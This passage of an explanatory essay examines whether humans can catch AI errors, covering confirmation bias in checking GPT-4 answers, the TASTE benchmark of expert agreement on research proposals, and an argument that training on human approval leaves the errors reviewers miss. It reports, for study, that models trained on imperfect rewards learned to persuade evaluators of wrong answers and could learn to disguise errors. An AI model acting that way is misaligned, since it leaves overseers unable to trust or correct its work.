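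A person who answers the questions she knows and copies a model on the rest can outscore both the model and herself working alone, without anyone detecting an error. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and would score 55% alone by guessing the rest. If the model gets 60% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't, the combined score is 76%. If the model gets 95% right, the combined score is 97%, only two points above the model alone. In both cases, she adds nothing on the questions she can't answer, which are the ones she needs a way to check.

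In the same test data, the questions in a second task were about long stories that participants had no time to read, so they could rarely know an answer in advance. The number of messages had no significant relation to accuracy in that task, which fits the explanation.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a new experiment in which 106 British freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated which answer was right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that GPT-4 was correct most but not all of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

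The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants, who each spent about 16 hours on research, did about as well as they would have by copying the model.

The reason seems to be confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it and took this as a sign that it was right.

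Some increase in confidence is reasonable in that situation. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a user's research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing wrong, her confidence should rise to 81%. But average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to about 57%, because she will have rejected 30% of them outright. In the experiment it rose, but there were only twelve wrong answers, and web searches may have turned up the same material that had misled GPT-4 on those questions. Participants' research was still somewhat informative, since they moved towards wrong answers less than towards right ones.

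The suggestions were partly to blame, since experts judged that only 39% of those attached to the wrong answers would have led a layperson to the correct one. Recchia and colleagues caution that the results concern simple methods and people without expertise. Still, writing down their own estimate before seeing the model's answer did not protect these participants from its errors, which matters for any professional who reviews AI work.

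### What agreement with experts measures

An expert can usually settle which of two answers is right in law or surgery, but nobody knows in advance whether a research proposal will lead anywhere, and experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and treats expert opinion as the correct answer.

In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

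Before they discussed the proposals, two researchers preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Other disagreements were more fundamental. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work in new settings, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

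Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and nearly all the other models scored within the range expected by chance.

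Each model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A different way of estimating human agreement gives 83%, though it covers only 50 of the pairs. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the experts 69% of the time. This implies that it agreed only about a quarter of the time on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Both the experts and the models had instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models seem not to have followed them. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models did 17 points better on those pairs.

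Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%. A score well below 50% could mean that a model consistently prefers something the experts do not, but with 92 pairs it could also be bad luck.

To see what such a score measures, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each researcher identifies it with probability *a*, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Two researchers then agree with probability

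*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong.

| How often two researchers agree | How often each is right |
|---|---|
| 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |

On these assumptions, a perfect judge would score only 87% on the test, because 13% of the labels would be wrong. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it chose the better proposal about 64% of the time.

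The calculation fails if researchers make the same mistakes, which is the problem of false agreement again, this time among experts instead of AI models. Suppose everyone in a field overrates a fashionable method, and so prefers the worse proposal in the same 30% of pairs, but judges the rest correctly. Any two researchers would agree every time, and a model that always picked the better proposal would score 70%. The test would rank it below a model that had learned the field's bias.

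Checking the judgements against results would avoid this. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) does so for choices that AI agents faced mid-task. A model picks the more promising direction, and the recorded outcome shows which was correct. The paper also notes that judgements of research ideas often reverse once somebody has carried out the ideas. This does not show that the experts in *TASTE* were wrong. A proposal about the risks of future AI systems, however, may have no result to check for years. Baig and colleagues use expert agreement because they have no better measure, and they selected the pairs on which experts agree most.

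Both the researchers and Fable 5 might also do better with more effort. A reader commenting on the version of *TASTE* posted on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which matches the published schedule of 150 minutes for every 15 proposals. The reader also objected that Fable 5 had used little text to reason and could not search the web.

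### Errors that survive approval

The experiments so far treat the errors as fixed. But developers train models on human approval, and people who use AI for research keep the outputs that look right to them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this selection changes which errors remain. They are concerned about a plan to have AI agents take over more and more AI safety research.

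When a task has no clear criteria and human judgement of it is systematically flawed, a model trained on reviewers' approval learns to avoid the errors they notice but not the ones they overlook. The remaining errors are therefore mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even without any intent to deceive.

The conclusion about the remaining errors follows, but it does not follow that the work gets worse. Take 1,000 drafts, of which 200 contain an error that a reviewer catches 90% of the time and 20 contain a subtle one that she catches 10% of the time. She never rejects a correct draft. Training on her verdicts could have quite different results:

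| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share of errors she catches | Share wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 20 | 83% | 4.6% |
| Training corrects all obvious errors | 0 | 20 | 10% | 1.8% |
| Training corrects half and disguises half | 0 | 120 | 10% | 10.9% |

In the middle row, the reviewer is nearly useless because the model has already learned what she could teach it, and the accepted work is better than before. In the bottom row, the model has learned to make some wrong drafts look right, and the accepted work is more than twice as bad. With these numbers, training does harm once the model disguises more than about 16% of the obvious errors. In both rows, the reviewer sees hardly any faults in the drafts.

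The danger therefore depends on whether training models on approval makes their errors harder to notice. In the 2024 experiments described in the opening section, models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators of wrong answers. This is some evidence that such training can hide errors, though none of the tasks was research.

The court filings are evidence for the opposite. Invented cases are among the easiest errors to catch, and they get through because nobody checks for them. Selecting outputs by reviewer approval cannot remove errors the reviewer never looks for, so a careless reviewer leaves obvious errors in place along with subtle ones. The medical studies are inconclusive because they show that doctors miss AI errors, but not that they miss them more often than colleagues' errors of the same kind.

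Bowkis and colleagues do not test their argument experimentally, and they concede that many errors of current models are still relatively easy to catch. They suggest several tests. In one, a team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. Another possibility is to use tasks that are hard for laypeople but easy for experts, who can supply the correct answers. To test selection in particular, researchers could train one copy of a model on lay approval and another on experts' verdicts, then compare the share of each copy's errors that new lay reviewers catch. If reviewers caught a smaller share of the first copy's errors, and its accepted work contained more errors, the argument would hold for that task.

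They also describe a failure that can occur even when every paper is correct. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a new model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, all ten would mislead at once about 6 times in a million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, they can all mislead at once 10% of the time. A reviewer who checks the papers one by one will not notice this shared risk. Ashoo's last step is similar: a medical answer cites sound studies but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

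In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot count on this, because a mistake may come to light only when a dangerous model is released. For ordinary uses, a developer can at least keep some reviewers' verdicts out of training, so that the model cannot learn to satisfy those reviewers in particular. It may still learn to exploit blind spots they share with everyone else.

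### What a person can add

Human audit has a poor record in many of these tests, partly because they ask people to do what they do worst, which is to find a mistake in a fluent text with nothing to go on but the text. Whether a person improves the result depends on who knows more. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on her own, 95% of the time after correct AI advice and 60% after wrong advice:

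| How often the AI is right | Doctor alone | Doctor with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 78% |
| 75% | 80% | 86% |
| 95% | 80% | 93% |

Despite her severe automation bias, she and the AI together outperform either alone in the middle row. In the bottom row, she does better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone would do better still. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that found this pattern across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. The combination usually beat both when people outperformed the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

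People therefore add most when they have information the model lacks. A doctor who only reads the chatbot's advice about the lump is in much the same position as the junior clinicians. A doctor who sees the woman can collect evidence the chatbot never had, by feeling the lump, asking whether it has grown and finding out about weight loss the woman forgot to mention.

A human reviewer can also object to the question they were asked. A lawyer who checks a contract against a list of requirements may point out that the client should not sign any contract, or that the list omits the risk the client worries about most. The software maintainers who rejected code that had passed every test did something similar. In *TASTE*, discussions exposed misreadings and differences in values that were not apparent from the scores.

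Finally, a person can be held to account. A doctor or lawyer can lose money, insurance and her licence, and this threat works best against errors she could have caught with reasonable effort, such as an invented court case. Holding her liable for errors that nobody in her position would notice gives injured clients someone to claim from, but it will not reduce the number of errors. Reviewers also need enough time and money to do the work. The auditors in Gujarat had too little money to take real measurements, and a doctor whose hospital allows her one minute per AI-written note will sign it without checking it properly.
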